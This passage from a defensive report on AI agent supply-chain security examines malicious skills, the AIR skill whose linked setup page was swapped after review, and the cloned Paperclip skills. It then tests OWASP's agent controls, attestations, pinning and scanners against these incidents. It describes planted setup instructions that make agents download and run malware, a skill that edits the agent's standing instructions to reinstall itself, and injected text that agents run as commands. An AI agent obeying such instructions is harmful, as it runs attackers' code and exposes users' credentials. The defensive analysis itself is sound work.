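A skill combines several of these risks. It has a main file, SKILL.md, which the agent reads when it uses the skill, and can also include scripts and other documents. The agent usually runs the scripts with the user's permissions. More than half of the skills on ClawHub, a large public registry, contain no code, so a conventional malware scanner has little to examine in them.

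Estimates of how many skills are malicious vary widely. The security company ESET analysed about 900,000 skills in the first half of 2026 and classed about 25,000 as suspicious and over 3,000 as malicious, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026). Paubox reports the same figures as a fivefold rise in malicious skills in three months, from about 600. But the number of skills scanned rose fifteenfold over the same period, from 60,000, so the malicious share fell from about 1 percent to about a third of a percent.

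Bitdefender, another security company, had found malicious content in about 17 percent of the skills it analysed soon after the launch of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. The sample came from one platform in its first weeks, so the figure doesn't describe skills in general.

A skill that looks wrong may be badly made rather than malicious. Unit 42 sorted 163,754 "deviations" in skills by likely intent. It attributed 81.1 percent to developers' oversights, most often documentation errors, and 18.9 percent to adversarial intent. These are shares of deviations, so they don't mean that 18.9 percent of skills are malicious.

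Most of these counts depend on what an analyst can see in the skill's files. Zenity (2026) instead has a live agent use each skill in a sealed environment with fake passwords, and records what happens. It found dozens of malicious skills. Over 30 percent of the dangerous ones got the agent to download and run files from an attacker's server. One contained a command to change the agent's standing instructions so that the agent would reinstall the skill if anyone deleted it. Zenity sells agent security. Its announcement doesn't give the number of skills it ran, so readers can't calculate what share were malicious.

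### A skill that changed after review

In June 2026 the security firm AIR tested whether a skill could pass review and become harmful later. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR wrote a skill for building web pages with Stitch, a Google design tool, and proposed it to a marketplace repository with about 36,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, which made the skill look popular. AIR then advertised it on Instagram.

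The skill included an instruction for the agent to follow setup steps on a website that AIR controlled. At first the link led to Google's real documentation, and every scanner AIR tried rated the skill safe. After people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address, but a real attacker could have used it to read files or reach internal systems.

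AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on company accounts. Nobody else has confirmed the number, and AIR was about to launch its own skill marketplace. The weakness exists regardless of the number, because the scanners examined the files in the skill, while the harmful instructions were on a page that AIR could change at any time. *Technical Report* (2026), a survey of threats from skills, rates outside links that can control an agent as only a medium risk. That makes sense in general, since many skills have good reasons to use outside material, but a medium rating is easy to ignore.

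### The cloned Paperclip skills

An attacker used a similar delay in a real campaign the following month. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes how the attacker copied the repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, under a similar name. The copied skills were harmless when they appeared on the marketplace skills.sh on 5 July. On 11 July the attacker added a setup guide with a command that downloaded and ran a program for stealing passwords and keys.

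The main skill files still described legitimate tasks. They sent the agent to the setup guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip, and some sent it to another skill first. A reviewer who opened only the main file would have seen nothing dangerous. The guide also called the attacker's copy the only supported way to install Paperclip and warned the agent against the genuine package.

By 2 August the install counters on skills.sh for all the skills in the family added up to more than 1.7 million. Someone who installed six of the skills could be counted six times, and the total includes installs from before the skills became malicious. An install also did no harm unless the agent then followed the setup guide or ran the attacker's software. Zenity Labs doesn't know how many people were affected, and the number could be far below 1.7 million.

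The same attacker also published two PyPI packages with similar malware. Security researchers found one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The malicious skills stayed up for three weeks and were on the marketplace's trending list for part of that time. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs. The contrast is striking because the attacker and purpose were the same, though one campaign can't prove that skill marketplaces are always slower to catch malware.

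### Old and new risks in honest skills

Skills by honest authors can also be dangerous. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines all 48,682 skills on ClawHub for accidental flaws. It distinguishes between risks that skills inherit from ordinary software and risks that exist only because an agent uses them. Automated tools flagged possible problems, and the researchers then checked 3,428 cases by hand.

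The inherited risks are outdated dependencies and bugs in a skill's own code. Of the skills whose dependencies the researchers could identify, 49.6 percent relied on a version with a known vulnerability. These made up only 3.2 percent of all skills, since most don't list any dependencies. Input from an agent could reach the vulnerable function in only 3 percent of the affected skills. Bugs in the skills' own code were rarer but more dangerous. The researchers confirmed 315 skills in which text supplied by an agent could run as a command. They tried to exploit 22 of these bugs in a test environment and succeeded with 21.

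One of the new risks comes from installation advice. Li and colleagues estimate that 910 skills have risky instructions in SKILL.md, such as downloading a script and running it immediately, and about 40 have them in an installation script. The agent's software doesn't run the installation script automatically, but the model reads SKILL.md each time and may decide to follow it. The other new risk is a skill that prints a password or key in its output, where the model can read it and a later prompt injection can steal it. The researchers confirmed 22 such skills and estimated from a sample that there were about 125 more.

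Li and colleagues also tested 200 of the flagged skills with a live agent, planting hostile text in outside content such as an email or web page. The attack succeeded with 97 of them. In 95 of these, the agent copied the attacker's text into its own command line, where the computer ran it before the skill started. The attack reached a flaw in the skill itself in only 10 cases.

The researchers then repeated the 97 successful attacks with a tool that starts programs without interpreting the text as commands. Only 10 worked, compared with 92 in a rerun with the original tool. Much of the problem therefore lay in how the agent ran the skills, and removing a skill from the marketplace would not fix that. The agent used gpt-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model, so the overall success rate may be lower today. In a smaller test, the stronger gpt-4o refused text that was obviously code but still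 let through attacks that looked like ordinary input.

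## OWASP's nine recommended controls, tested against the incidents

OWASP offers its list as guidance, and the entry for ASI04 recommends nine controls. OWASP's draft separated ordinary software hygiene, which it wanted organisations to establish first, from practices specific to agents. It also recommended mock attacks with poisoned components, which the published controls leave out. Velida quotes the published wording of all nine:

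1. Teams sign prompts, tool definitions and manifests, and keep an SBOM, which Microsoft compares to the ingredients label on food, and an AIBOM, which adds models, prompts and tools. They repeat these checks periodically. A signature can vouch that a model is unchanged, that a certain process built it, or that it has a property such as a test score, according to the Coalition for Secure AI (2026). The control assumes that the signer is honest and the inventory is complete.
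2. Before installation, teams allow only approved components, pin their versions, look for deceptive names and reject anything unsigned. This assumes that the approved version was safe.
3. Sensitive agents run in sandboxes, closed environments with strict limits on network access or on requests to the operating system. Builds must also be reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces the same file. A sandbox works only if the harmful action lies outside the agent's normal job.
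4. Prompts, orchestration scripts and memory schemas (definitions of what an agent stores between sessions) go under version control, and a colleague reviews each change. This covers only text that the team itself controls.
5. Agents prove their identity to each other and sign every message. The check happens at each exchange and assumes that a known agent is still trustworthy.
6. While the agent runs, teams check signatures, hashes and inventories again and watch for unusual behaviour. Someone has to know what normal behaviour looks like and respond to alerts.
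7. Teams pin prompts, tools and configurations by content hash, a fingerprint that changes whenever the content does. New versions go out in stages, with comparison tests and automatic rollback. The hash has to cover everything that affects the agent.
8. A kill switch disables a compromised tool, prompt or agent connection everywhere at once. It assumes that someone discovers the compromise in time.
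9. Designers assume that the model or another component will fail or that an attacker will exploit it. They have to be able to separate components well enough to contain the damage.

A control can seem to be in place when only part of it is. Velida describes Biotrackr's base images, the ready-made systems its containers start from, as pinned because they specify version 10.0 of Microsoft's .NET software. But that version label is not a content hash, so the publisher can change what it points to.

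### The controls applied to the email server

Suppose the company in the email example had approved the last harmless version of postmark-mcp. It would have recorded one hash of the package's code and another of the tool descriptions the server sent to the agent.

Version 1.0.16 would have changed the code hash, and the company's software could then have refused to start the server. The description hash would probably have stayed the same, because the attacker added a line of code and had no need to change the description. A company that checked only descriptions would have let the new version through.

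The company would next have held the release for review. A reviewer who compared the two versions could have seen the line that added an unfamiliar email address, but one who only ran the server would probably have approved the release, because the server still seemed to work normally.

Restricting where the server could send data would have worked only if the company had checked the finished message, for example with a mail relay that compared each recipient with the company's customer list. A network rule that allowed connections only to Postmark would have failed, because the hidden copies went out through Postmark like any other email. Sophos makes the general point that sandboxing doesn't prevent abuse of the tools and credentials an agent needs. Checking the agent's request would also have failed, because the server added the extra recipient after receiving it.

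Once the company knew about the theft, it could have cancelled the server's Postmark key and blocked the package on every machine. This would have stopped further copies but not recovered those already sent. If the first version the company installed had been 1.0.16, the recorded hash would have belonged to the malicious code, so the company would have had to notice that Postmark wasn't the publisher.

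### Four incidents compared

The table rates the controls for a company that uses the affected component and applies each control itself. The ratings are inferences from the incident reports, not test results. Ratings for the skill that AIR changed after review are based on the assumption that a real attacker controlled the linked page.

| Control | postmark-mcp | Amazon Q | Nx | Skill with changed link |
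|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Signatures and inventories | Limits: an inventory helps find installed copies | Limits: an inventory identifies version 1.84.0 | Limits: the missing attestation is a warning | Limits: an inventory finds the skill but not the changed page |
| 2. Allowlists and pins | Prevents: Postmark wasn't the publisher, and a pin keeps the old version | Prevents: a pin keeps the previous version | Prevents: a lock file keeps the previous version | Does not help: the skill passed the scanners |
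| 3. Sandboxes and reproducible builds | Does not help: the copies used the permitted mail service | Limits: a working attack could delete less | Limits: the malware finds fewer secrets | Limits: the script reaches fewer files |
| 4. Reviewed prompts | Does not help: the change was in code | Does not help: the prompt came inside Amazon's release | Does not help: the malware brought its own prompt | Does not help: the instructions were on an outside page |
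| 5. Authenticated agents | Does not help: no other agent took part | Does not help: same reason | Does not help: same reason | Does not help: same reason |
| 6. Runtime monitoring | Limits: mail records show the extra recipient | Limits: an alert could interrupt deletions | Limits: an alert could reveal the theft | Limits: an unexpected download stands out |
| 7. Hashes and staged rollout | Prevents: the code hash changes and review can find the line | Limits: the hash changes, but tests show no harm | Prevents: a hold outlasts the four hours online | Does not help: the hash covers the files, not the page |
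| 8. Kill switch | Limits: it stops further copies | Limits: it disables the extension after discovery | Limits: cancelling tokens early protects private repositories | Limits: it disables the skill after discovery |
| 9. Design for failure | Limits: a narrower mail account exposes less | Limits: backups and narrow permissions reduce the loss | Limits: short-lived tokens soon stop working | Limits: new scripts need approval |

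Staged rollout gets a weaker rating for the Amazon Q incident because the syntax error stopped the planted code from running, so a test of the extension's behaviour would have found nothing wrong. However, someone reading the change could have seen the instruction to delete files.

None of the nine controls, as usually applied, prevents the skill attack. A company could prevent it by saving a reviewed copy of every page that a skill tells the agent to follow, and hashing that copy too. The agent would then have kept using Google's real documentation. But somebody would have to review and update the copy whenever Google changed its instructions.

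### Malicious packages with valid attestations

The Nx attacker's releases lacked an attestation, but later attackers produced valid ones. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious package files under the name of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. SLSA (2026), a project that defines security levels for software builds, explains that every file had a genuine attestation naming the right repository and release process.

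A badly configured check had let an attacker's code run with the project's permissions. The code altered cached files that the release process later used. During the release, the attacker's code took the temporary identity token that let the project sign and publish packages. The attestations correctly recorded where the build took place, but the attacker's code was running inside that build.

npm's attestations reach SLSA's Build Level 2, which links a package to its source repository and build system. SLSA disputes reports that the packages had met Level 3, which also requires isolation, so that one build can't alter another's cache or reach the signing key. A Level 3 system would have blocked this route, though SLSA adds that it wouldn't have corrected the faulty check that let the attacker in.

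Users who checked for the expected repository and build system would still have accepted the TanStack packages. The release runs had failed, however, so an alert for packages published by failed runs could have exposed the attack within minutes. Users could also get packages from an independent party that rebuilds them from source on its own machines, without the poisoned cache.

Isolation would probably not have stopped the October attack on LiteLLM, because that attacker controlled the repositories. SLSA's separate source attestations record whether a change went through review. Users could reject releases that lack this evidence, though an attacker with enough control might be able to change the review rules too.

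Attestations are still useful against impostors. The developer of postmark-mcp could have signed the package, but could not have produced a valid attestation from Postmark's repository. To catch this, a user has to check which repository the attestation names, not just that an attestation exists.

### Pinning and delayed fixes

A project can pin the packages it names, but those packages set their own version rules for the packages they depend on. He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025), in *Pinning Is Futile*, simulated how npm projects' dependencies changed over 12 months. Pinning only the direct dependencies left projects with more outdated and vulnerable packages. It even increased exposure to malicious updates in the 26 percent of sampled GitHub repositories that had at least 498 direct and indirect dependencies.

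The increase comes from the way npm chooses versions. Where possible, npm shares one copy of a package among everything that needs it. Pins can make sharing harder, so a large project may end up with more packages in total, any of which may still accept new versions automatically.

Pinning can still be useful, despite this result and the paper's title. A lock file records the exact version of every package in an application, including the indirect ones. But a package generally can't pass its lock file on to the people who install it, and generating a new lock file can bring in new releases. Likewise, pinning the version of an MCP server started with npx usually leaves its dependencies free to change.

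He and his colleagues also simulated pinning inside 100 important npm packages, which reduced the average spread of malicious updates by nearly 30 percent. The reduction could reach 75 percent if npm let packages pass their complete set of pins to users, a change individual companies can't make.

Pinning also keeps old bugs in place. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found that nearly a quarter of packages still relied on vulnerable or outdated versions, and identified slow adoption of fixes as a main cause of long exposure. Li and colleagues found that 78.3 percent of skills with a vulnerable dependency were published with a flaw that was already publicly known. Pinning such a skill on its release day would preserve the flaw.

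A compromise is to wait before accepting an update. In July 2025 GitHub added this option, called a cooldown, to Dependabot, its tool for proposing dependency updates. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that use Dependabot. Only 135 adopted a cooldown in the first ten months, most often with a delay of seven days. Security was a motive in 83 of the 92 cases where the researchers could establish one.

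Tanaka and colleagues measured adoption of cooldowns, not whether they stopped attacks. A seven-day cooldown would have avoided the malicious Nx and LiteLLM releases, which were online for only hours. It would not have been enough for the Paperclip skills, which stayed malicious for three weeks, because a cooldown helps only if someone else finds the problem during the wait.

### Inventories and scanners

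The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) argues that organisations will need AIBOMs to manage AI supply chain risk effectively. Some experimental evidence supports using them to sort through known vulnerabilities. In *Execution-bound advisory automation for agentic AI*, Radanliev, Santos and colleagues combined inventories with records of what a system ran to work out which known flaws an attacker could exploit.

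Radanliev and colleagues tested about 10,000 component entries and reported an F1 score of 0.93 out of 1. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases found. Their method produced up to 42 percent fewer false alarms than matching an inventory against a list of vulnerabilities alone. But they used synthetic workloads, and they present the result as evidence that the method is feasible, not that it is accurate in real systems.

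Even an accurate inventory would not have detected the hidden copying in postmark-mcp, because it was not a known vulnerability when it began. The inventory would have helped afterwards to find every machine with the package installed.

Inventories also miss components that an agent picks up during a task, such as a software library that a blog post recommends. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Taxonomy of Attack Vectors and Defense Strategies* that tools run only with cryptographic proof of their origin. This would help with unknown publishers but not with a case like TanStack.

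Scanners have trouble with skills because a harmful instruction can look like an ordinary one. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports that conventional code and malware scanners often can't detect prompt injection in skills. Tools built to scan skills can miss malicious ones too. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) describes getting malicious skills past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners used by skills.sh. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a skill is safe.

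### MCP's authentication rules and registries

MCP had no authorization rules when it launched in November 2024. Dhamsania (2026) traces the changes since then in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*. In March 2025, the specification added a framework based on OAuth 2.1, a standard for giving one program limited access to another without sharing a password. From June 2025, clients had to request access tokens for a specific service, so that a malicious server couldn't obtain tokens meant for another server.

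The November 2025 version of the specification recommended a new way for clients to identify themselves. In July 2026, the specification deprecated an older method and required clients to check which login service had issued a response. Servers built under the early rules may not have adopted these changes.

The rules make it harder to steal or misuse access, but following them doesn't make a server trustworthy. A server like postmark-mcp could comply with all of them and still copy every email it had permission to send.

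Registries and gateways can add checks that the login rules don't provide. Dhamsania reports that Microsoft recommends a gateway to verify each call's token and a registry that pins tool definitions and detects changes. The registry would catch an attacker who rewrote a tool description after approval, but it would have missed the postmark-mcp change unless it also checked the code.

A gateway can also make a kill switch more precise. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP05 Implement dynamic capability toggling* recommends controls that let operators disable one tool while the rest of the agent keeps working. Okta's kill switch for agents is slower to use because an administrator has to disable the agent's record, the linked application and the authorization server by hand. This stops the agent from getting new tokens, but existing tokens may still work until they expire. Dhamsania advises against loading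 credentials when a server starts, because a token held in the server's memory is hard to revoke.

### The cost for small teams

Velida counts five of the nine controls as fully in place in Biotrackr and four as partial, even though the system has only one agent and a fixed set of tools. The missing parts include the SBOM and AIBOM, runtime hash checks, and switches for individual tools. Velida considers these critical for systems that load tools dynamically or use MCP servers, which also have more components to check.

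Signing has become easier. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* explains that most teams left their software unsigned because signing meant protecting and replacing long-lived private keys. Sigstore, a free signing service, removes much of that work. The TanStack attackers obtained their valid signatures through Sigstore, so teams that use it still need to secure the build.

Many components come from maintainers with little time for these controls. *Understanding npm Developers' Practices, Challenges, and Recommendations for Secure Package Development* (2026) asked developers how often they updated or audited their dependencies. Fifteen answered "monthly", the most common response, and 14 answered "never". Only about 75 developers answered the question, so the results can't give a reliable rate for npm as a whole.

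Checking every component separately is also a lot of work for the companies that use them. SLSA suggests that a trusted organisation could examine the evidence for a package once and publish a signed summary, which other users could check instead of examining the evidence themselves. Small teams would save the most effort, but they would also depend on one more supplier.
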